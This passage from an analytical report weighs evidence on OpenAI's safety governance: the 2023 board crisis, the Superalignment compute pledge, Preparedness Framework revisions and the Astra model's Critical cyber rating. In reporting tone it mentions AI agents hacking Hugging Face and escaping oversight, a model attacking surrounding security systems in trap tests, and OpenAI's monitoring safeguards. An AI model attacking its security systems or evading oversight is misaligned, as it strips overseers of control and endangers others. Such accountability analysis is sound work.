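| Sam Altman | The chief executive whom the board dismissed | He was a defendant, and Musk wanted the court to remove him |
| David Schizer | None; he testified as an expert on nonprofits | Musk's side paid him |

The witnesses' statements didn't always serve these interests. Murati competes with OpenAI but testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and Sutskever wrote down his complaints before he had a rival company to promote. Statements like these deserve more weight than ones that simply help the speaker's side.

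Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In his testimony, he answered questions from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, about what a nonprofit board should do if certain facts were true. His opinion therefore helps to judge the conduct Molo described, but it is not evidence that the conduct occurred.

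### The GPT-4 test in India

One of the incidents concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023) described its process in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had established the joint board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached them had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including the results of any adversarial testing, and the joint board reviewed the model on that basis. Microsoft wrote that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

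However, people in India had apparently used GPT-4 before the review was complete. Microsoft quietly tested the model there through Bing in 2022, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet that summarised The New Yorker's investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, had already written to Altman about the incident. They said Microsoft first denied the test, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee reported it.

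In a post that is still online, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot named Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. The complaint fits the reported dates, though it does not show which model the chatbot used. Neither the letter nor the magazine article is sworn testimony, but Microsoft's reversal is better evidence than the complaint because a company has little reason to admit to a test that never happened.

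OpenAI's directors seem to have found out about the test by chance. According to Madhyamam, someone told McCauley informally after a board meeting, and Altman had not mentioned it. His silence could have been concealment, but the same account also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. If both details are right, some people at OpenAI knew Microsoft wanted to run the test, but Altman may not have known it had gone ahead. A director trying to oversee safety would have been equally uninformed in either case.

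If the accounts are accurate, the incident clearly shows a safety rule failing under commercial pressure, but Microsoft broke the rule, apparently against OpenAI's advice. The incident also happened before the White House commitments of July 2023, so it didn't breach them. It is more relevant to how much outsiders can learn from a developer's description of its own procedures. Microsoft's statement that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4 could be accurate if the review came before the general release in March 2023, but someone who read it at the time of the summit would not have learned that the model had reached users before the review.

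*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an article from the time of the trial, lists the India test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. If the test did contribute, it probably mattered to the directors mainly because of how they had heard about it.

### What the directors heard about safety reviews

A dispute over other GPT-4 features is more serious for Altman because it concerns something he reportedly told the board himself. Keach Hagey, a journalist and Altman's biographer, reported in 2025 that when the directors discussed three contested additions to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, Altman told them the joint safety board had approved all three. Toner asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one. Hagey's account is journalism, not testimony, but the claim is unusually easy to check because the joint board either approved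 a feature or didn't. Altman may have made an honest mistake, but the directors would still have gone on believing something false if Toner hadn't asked for evidence.

Toner made a broader accusation in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show, where she was not under oath. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also accused him of withholding information and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). In her video testimony two years later, she said that no single incident was behind the dismissal and described a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Toner said she wasn't surprised to learn about ChatGPT from Twitter because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", according to Lopatto (2026), a reporter who covered the trial live.

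Other former directors supported parts of this account under oath. Zilis said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She testified that she had at first been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. The three are not fully independent witnesses, because Toner and McCauley had reason to defend a decision they had made together and Zilis is close to Musk. Still, Altman hasn't disputed that the board received no advance notice of ChatGPT.

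The most specific sworn allegation is Murati's, mentioned earlier, about legal clearance to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré. McCauley may have described the same episode. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, relaying Business Insider's account of the testimony, reports that she alleged Altman had misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. OpenAI had announced that model shortly before Altman's dismissal.

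Murati is the better witness on this point because Altman made the statement to her, whereas McCauley may have heard about it from others. But whether it was false depends on what the lawyers had told Altman, and he might have misunderstood them. Schizer considered a version of these facts in which Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said it didn't need one. He testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

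His answer is sensible, and Toner's description of the science makes it more persuasive. She called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. Directors who can't easily judge whether a model is dangerous can at least ask whether the agreed review took place. If a chief executive answers incorrectly, they lose their most practical check.

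Under oath, Altman disagreed with the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His statement addresses the general accusation but is of limited use for assessing any one incident. The records of the joint safety board and the lawyers' messages about GPT-4 Turbo would be more informative than anyone's opinion of his character.

### Sutskever's memos

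In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever and others compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman's conduct for the board. According to The New Yorker, they used annotated internal messages and other documents to accuse Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Tech Brew reported that one memo opened with a list of his alleged patterns of behaviour, the first of which was "Lying".

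Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz discussed their 16,000-word New Yorker article on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and seen previously undisclosed internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also drew on notes Dario Amodei made while working at OpenAI. Some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman "could not be trusted" with his role, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

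At the trial, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. His testimony establishes that the memo is genuine and that he didn't invent the complaint after leaving, but not that the accusations are true, since he could have been sincerely mistaken.

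There are reasons to doubt Sutskever's judgement. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at OpenAI in October 2023, shortly before the board acted, so Sutskever may have had a personal grievance. The consequences he listed in the memo were a loss of trust and of productivity, which any badly managed company might suffer. However, collecting documents was risky for an employee, and the documents don't depend on his motives. The memos are therefore best treated as a guide to evidence that an independent investigator could check.

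### The review by WilmerHale

In December 2023, a committee of Taylor and Summers chose two lawyers from WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety, security, the speed of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or other outsiders. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

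Taylor, who was also a witness at the trial according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, had made the same point to reporters in March 2024. He was not under oath then, and he called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, 2024). He and Summers relied on the review again when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist two months later. They wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated" Altman's replacement, according to Channel Futures. This claim about whether the directors had to act differs slightly from the summary's claim about why they did.

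Other testimony supports the finding about motive. Murati said that her issues with Altman were "very much around management", particularly his habit of telling different people opposite things, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the board dismissed Altman over a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. At the trial, she repeated that the directors had not been mainly worried about ChatGPT's safety. The people who made the decision therefore give little support to the popular story that the board acted to stop a dangerous invention.

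A dismissal over trust can still reveal something about safety promises. If the directors thought they couldn't rely on Altman's reports, and some of those reports were about safety reviews, their distrust also affected their ability to oversee safety. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with this. The summary contains no finding on the India test, the GPT-4 features or the review of GPT-4 Turbo. It does record that the directors' 17 November statement accurately described their reasons, so WilmerHale accepted that they had acted over candour.

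Outsiders also have to take the review largely on trust. OpenAI published a summary of about a page instead of the lawyers' work. OODA Loop described a report that WilmerHale had submitted but OpenAI had not published. The New Yorker, however, reported that no written report had come out, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. These accounts don't make clear whether a full written report exists.

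Taylor and Summers had not been directors during the events, so they were better placed to judge than anyone who had taken sides. But they had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and finding that he should not have returned would have reopened the crisis. They may have handled this conflict of interest well. A published report would have let readers check, for example, whether the lawyers had compared the joint safety board's records with what Altman told the directors.

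The summary is good evidence that the directors did not dismiss Altman to stop an unsafe product. It is much weaker evidence that they had received accurate information about safety, because OpenAI published no finding on that point and the sworn testimony came two years later, in 2026.

### Which faults the crisis exposed

The crisis showed that OpenAI's board could not enforce a decision without the consent of employees, who could leave, and investors, who could make it easy for them to leave. This is true even if Altman was honest and the directors deserved to lose.

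It also shows that important news did not reach the directors through the channels meant for it. The launch of ChatGPT is enough to establish this, and the India test strengthens the point because it involved a safety procedure. Considerable evidence, including sworn statements from people who had worked closely with Altman, suggests but does not prove that he deliberately kept the board uninformed. He denies it, and no court or published investigation has made a finding on the question.

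The evidence about the board's independence is mixed. Half of the six directors worked for OpenAI, including Altman, the chief executive. McCauley testified that after Toner published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI, Altman misled another director about McCauley's position on whether Toner should leave the board. If that is true, he was trying to influence who would supervise him. But four directors, including one of his senior executives, voted to remove him, which a board under his control would not have done. More worryingly, the new directors took office under a settlement that Altman's return had made necessary. That suggests the new board may have lacked independence, but it doesn't prove that the board deferred to him.

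The evidence also only suggests that a lack of staff hindered the board. The directors relied on the chief scientist to assemble their case, Toner had to check a safety approval herself, and McCauley heard some news about the India test in conversation. With a few investigators of its own, the board would probably have learned these things earlier and could have investigated properly before it voted. Still, none of the witnesses appears to have said that the board asked for such help and did not get it.

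The crisis can't show whether OpenAI kept its later promises, since it adopted its Preparedness Framework after Altman had returned and signed the Seoul commitments the following May. The crisis also didn't directly test an earlier safety promise, because management didn't defy an order from the directors to delay a model. The directors tried to change who ran the company, which is a larger demand. Employees who threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal might well have accepted a three-month delay to a release.

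The board's membership also changed, which could have improved or weakened oversight. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In March 2024 OpenAI added three more directors, reinstated Altman as a director, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. A hotline might have alerted the directors to the India test sooner. However, none of the announced changes gave the board its own investigators or made it easier to dismiss a chief executive whom most of the staff would follow to another company.

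## What happened to OpenAI's safety promises after the board was replaced?

OpenAI had already made several public promises about safety when Altman returned in November 2023, and it has made more since. Some of them later became hard to keep. Comparing the wording of each promise with what OpenAI did can show whether the company kept it, broke it, or weakened it by rewriting it. In several cases, the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

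### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before Altman's dismissal, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The Superalignment team was meant to solve this problem within four years. Its leaders were to be Sutskever and Jan Leike, who already led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power that AI researchers need for almost every experiment. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

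How much OpenAI had promised depends on what the 20% was a share of. "Secured to date" most naturally means the computing power that OpenAI owned or had contracted for by July 2023, not what it would acquire later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this came to 100 units, making the pledge worth 20. If OpenAI used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 375 over the four years, and the pledge would cover only about 5% of that. Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI ran would expect 75 units. Under either reading, outsiders needed the total and a schedule to check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge.

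The team apparently didn't get the promised amount, however the promise is read. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI had never allocated the compute. Leike resigned that month, explaining on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities and thought it should spend much more effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

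Leike's complaint was more than an ordinary budget dispute because OpenAI had publicly promised his team a specific share of its compute, and the anonymous sources agreed with him. Still, heads of research teams often want more compute than they get, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it, but he didn't claim that the team had received its share.

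OpenAI's wording gives it a possible defence. It promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said in the same announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute". The four years also run until July 2027. OpenAI's use of compute has grown so much that it may since have spent the equivalent of a fifth of its 2023 stock on alignment. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models for dangerous behaviour added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run them. However, monitoring current models is not the same as researching how to control much smarter ones.

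The defence is also hard to reconcile with how OpenAI presented the pledge, as support for a new team that it called its "chief basic research bet". OpenAI closed that team after about ten months. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI broke its promise to the team, but how much it spent on the wider problem is unclear.

### The exit agreements

In the same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. Employees who refused risked losing company equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

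OpenAI hadn't publicly promised that former staff could speak freely, so the agreements did not break a safety promise. But they made broken promises harder to discover, because former staff had a lot to lose by telling outsiders about a skipped test or a promised research budget that was never delivered.

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may have signed without reading the relevant passages, since chief executives sign many long documents. If so, the person with the final say on OpenAI's safety decisions did not know that his company was paying people for silence.

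Altman also promised to fix OpenAI's exit paperwork. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, released most of them from the duty not to criticise it, and removed that duty from the standard documents. OpenAI appears to have kept this promise, but it acted only after a journalist had published the terms and it had little to gain by defending them.

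OpenAI later gave current staff some rights inside the company. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, they can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advice managers received. These rights help the overseers more than the public, because an employee who uses them is still speaking only to OpenAI.

### The closed teams

OpenAI has closed four safety teams in roughly two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's conduct since its restructuring. The teams were Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness.

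When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, it said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as leader of the AGI Readiness team, which had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. OpenAI moved the team's members to other groups. In September 2024, it had created the Mission Alignment team to explain and promote its mission among staff and the public. It reassigned that small team in February 2026, gave its leader the title of chief futurist and described the change as a routine reorganisation.

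The closure of the Preparedness team looks more serious because the team worked on the catastrophic risks covered by OpenAI's safety framework. According to the campaign, the closure came just before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. Some of the team's functions exist elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, may examine these reviews under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee.

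OpenAI usually defends such changes by arguing that safety work belongs throughout the company. This has some merit, because a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may notice a problem months before a separate team would. But that researcher often answers to a manager with a release date, and outsiders have a harder time seeing how many people work on safety.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have promised that any of these teams would last, except Superalignment, which had a four-year plan. It did promise in Seoul to give its internal accountability arrangements sufficient resources. Closing a team would breach that promise only if the work then lacked staff or authority, and counting the names on an organisation chart can't establish this. It is therefore unclear whether the three later closures breached the promise. Figures for safety staff and their compute before and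 after each closure would help considerably to settle the question.

### The missing word in the mission statement

In older tax filings, OpenAI described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Willison found that OpenAI used a shorter statement in its 2024 filing, which omits "safely" and says only that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The *Report Card* campaign accuses OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its mission as part of the restructuring.

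The change is real, but OpenAI had used the shorter sentence long before. The mission in its 2018 Charter is almost word for word the same, and a separate commitment to safety research follows it. In April 2025, OpenAI likewise opened its Preparedness Framework with the short mission and then committed to developing AI "safely". Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of the company, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated OpenAI compliant on that point.

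OpenAI weakened its promise in the tax filings by dropping the word "safely". The change probably made little practical difference, because nobody could have tested a model against that word. The wording may matter more in future, since the restructuring agreements require directors of the for-profit company to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Directors can easily argue that AI which causes a disaster doesn't benefit humanity, but they can no longer cite the word "safely" in support.

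### How OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is the most detailed safety promise OpenAI has made, and the company has had to apply it to several powerful models. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, and replaced it on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version has a sharper focus and stronger requirements.

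OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development.

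The new version of the framework no longer required OpenAI to track persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also moved nuclear risks and a model's ability to copy itself to a list of subjects for further research, and gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attacks by its own testers.

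The revision also added a new requirement that staff report on a model's safeguards, including how well they work and what risk remains. For models with High hacking ability, OpenAI requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The revision therefore weakened the promise on persuasion, which matters most to people worried about elections, but strengthened commitments on other risks, such as cyberattacks.

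The most disputed addition lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

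This clause has a sensible rationale. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model protect few people and mostly drive customers to the less careful company. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If a rival's safeguards rated 4 out of 10 and OpenAI's rated 8, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still meet the requirement to be more protective. OpenAI would also be the judge of whether the overall risk had grown, and when several companies each add a little risk, each can honestly call its own share small.

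Announcing the change would at least let outsiders object. However, another passage lets the Safety Advisory Group consider rivals' releases when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, without requiring anyone to announce this. That clause weakened the framework from the day OpenAI adopted it, even if the company never uses the clause.

Management also keeps most of the power to apply the rules. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He can decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse these decisions.

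### Astra and the Critical threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and had not worked out what safeguards one would need. Before OpenAI has such a model, the table of thresholds in its Preparedness Framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In a later section, OpenAI writes that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published that year, pointed out that OpenAI had yet to specify its responses to Critical capabilities.

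The gap became important sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the Critical level.

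OpenAI had to choose between following the rule, which meant delaying its best model, and releasing the model under standards it had not yet written into the framework. It had already delayed some training after the Hugging Face attack, and from 7 August it paused Astra activities that did not meet new security requirements. Work that met the requirements continued, so the pause was partial, although the table seems to describe a complete halt.

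OpenAI says its safeguards were good enough. It isolated the systems in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's network access, and monitored its reasoning and actions. If the monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. At release, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

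These are substantial measures, and a company that didn't care about its framework would be unlikely to publish a finding that made its product harder to sell. But OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results. Under the framework, it should also set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the September post gives the 91.5% without a minimum acceptable figure. Other safeguards may catch many of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, but readers can't compare the combined protection with a standard set beforehand.

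OpenAI was supposed to define the safeguards before reaching the Critical level. Not For Private Gain's main objection is that OpenAI improvised them once it already had the model. The group also points out that the framework still describes OpenAI's structure from before the restructuring. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it "will evolve" the framework, which confirms that the company had not updated it before the warning about Astra.

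The order matters because people who write a standard in advance don't know which model it will delay. People who write it in August, with test results in front of them and a launch planned for September, may choose requirements that the model can meet, even if they are trying to be honest. But OpenAI could learn things from Astra that it couldn't have guessed in April 2025, and detailed rules written then might have protected against the wrong attacks. That is a good reason to revise a standard later, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's framework had no Critical standard to revise.

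OpenAI therefore broke its commitment to update the framework first, although it had written only that it "expected" to do so. It is unclear whether it also broke the rule about halting development. The table does not specify where OpenAI must set out its Critical safeguards, so the company could argue that its August posts were sufficient and that Astra officially reached the threshold only in September. Critics can answer that some development continued while OpenAI was still defining and installing the new controls. It is also unclear whether the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Critics had already questioned OpenAI's compliance when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

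California's Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

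### Has OpenAI updated the framework since?

The April 2025 version of the framework appears to have still been current at the end of November 2026. OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, when it published a separate document for regulators. The company had promised to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. A review that changed nothing would have kept that promise, but it is not clear whether OpenAI held one.

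OpenAI has described newer practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers write a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why a training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". By 18 November it said it had introduced such safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. These practices may well be stricter than anything in the 2025 framework. But OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post without publishing a new version of its rules, and outsiders would have no list of changes.

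On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with proof that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The safeguard requirement is close to what OpenAI wrote about Critical models in 2025, but OpenAI now wants rivals to accept the same limits, partly because of the competitive disadvantage of a pause in September. The proposal is too new to have been tested in a situation where following it would hurt OpenAI.

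### What these cases can show

The cases show that OpenAI's published promises didn't reliably control its conduct, and that it sometimes failed to keep them when doing so became burdensome. It didn't give the Superalignment team the compute it had announced, and it reached the Critical level before updating the framework that was supposed to prepare it.

These cases don't establish how often OpenAI breaks its safety promises. Journalists and critics wrote about them because something seemed to have gone wrong, and a promise that OpenAI quietly kept would rarely attract an article. Dividing the number of broken promises here by the total would therefore exaggerate the rate of failure. The selection also leaves out some restraint that required sacrifice, such as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. But critics can't list breaches that nobody outside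 the company has discovered, so the count could also understate the rate. Estimating a rate requires choosing the promises before knowing how they turned out.

The cases also do not show that replacing the board caused the failures. If the people who spoke to Fortune are right that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute, the shortfall began in the summer of 2023, while Toner and McCauley were still directors. The exit agreements predated the new board too. The later failures happened under directors with clearer powers over safety, but nobody can know what the old board would have done with Astra.

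Some promises were easier for OpenAI to get around than others. It could leave the compute pledge unfulfilled for months because it had published no schedule, and the word "expect" made the missed update easier to excuse. The promise to fix the exit paperwork was much harder to get around, since hundreds of former employees would have known at once if OpenAI had not released them.

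## Does OpenAI's new structure give its promises more force?

OpenAI wrote most of its earlier safety promises alone and could change them without anyone else's agreement. In October 2025, it gave the governments of Delaware and California some promises that it can't withdraw by itself. It wanted to restructure its business, and the two states' attorneys general, who both had authority over the nonprofit, could have objected.

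OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed for changes, OpenAI left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. The two attorneys general allowed this on the conditions in the restructuring agreements, which consist of a memorandum between OpenAI and Bonta, dated 27 October, and a statement Jennings issued the next day.

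Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the new structure a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what would keep the Foundation independent of the company (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

### What OpenAI agreed to

The most important condition, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they can't weigh the mission against profit in these decisions and side with the stockholders.

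This is a strict rule, but it is hard to enforce because it governs directors' reasons. A director who wants to release a model early for the revenue can argue that an early release benefits humanity, and may believe it. It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Releasing a dangerous model is obviously a safety decision, but setting the size of the safety staff or the speed of training might not count as one. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish its interpretation of the rule.

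The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It has these powers through a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. It must also give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that materially weakens the shares. Investors therefore can't vote the directors out. However, the nonprofit's directors already had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, and they had to reinstate him because employees and investors could leave. The agreements preserve that authority but don't make it easier to use.

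The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board and oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release even if the model meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the framework is only a minimum. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

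OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board decision defining the committee's authority is public, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval.

The company must lend the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so a lack of staff would be at least partly the Foundation's own fault.

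Several smaller conditions should help outsiders check on the company. Within a year, the Foundation needed a second director who was not on the company's board. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year.

OpenAI can't end the memorandum unless the attorney general agrees in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes about it. This is close to what Schelling recommended, since OpenAI has given someone else the means to hurt it. The arrangement also lets someone enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

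An attorney general will act only if they know about a breach and are willing to spend money and political capital on it. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but not to get consent for them. It is unclear how much of that authority the Foundation could remove before Bonta had grounds to sue.

### Has the committee used its powers?

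The best evidence that the committee works comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many others the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He added that the committee had met no pushback, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites.

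Kolter's testimony is some evidence that the committee has real influence. He said under oath that directors had affected the release of particular models, which a committee set up for show would be unlikely to do. Nobody has shown that the 2023 board did the same.

But his testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. Kolter apparently didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The delays may have come before the restructuring, because the committee already had its authority in 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee, or that it asked for delays when they would do little harm to the business. Kolter was also testifying about his own committee, at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant.

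As far as is publicly known, the committee has never had to stop a release that management was determined to make, so it has not faced the kind of resistance that defeated the directors in 2023. OpenAI could help by publishing how long the two delays lasted and why they happened, which would probably reveal few commercial secrets.

### Independence and staff

The people who oversee the company through the Foundation are mostly the same people who direct it. At the start of September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but this power is of limited use if those directors would have to remove themselves. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps supervise his own work as chief executive.

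One advantage of the overlap between the boards is that the Foundation's directors see the same information as the company's directors. But both boards get that information from the same managers, so the overlap doesn't add a second source.

Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten:

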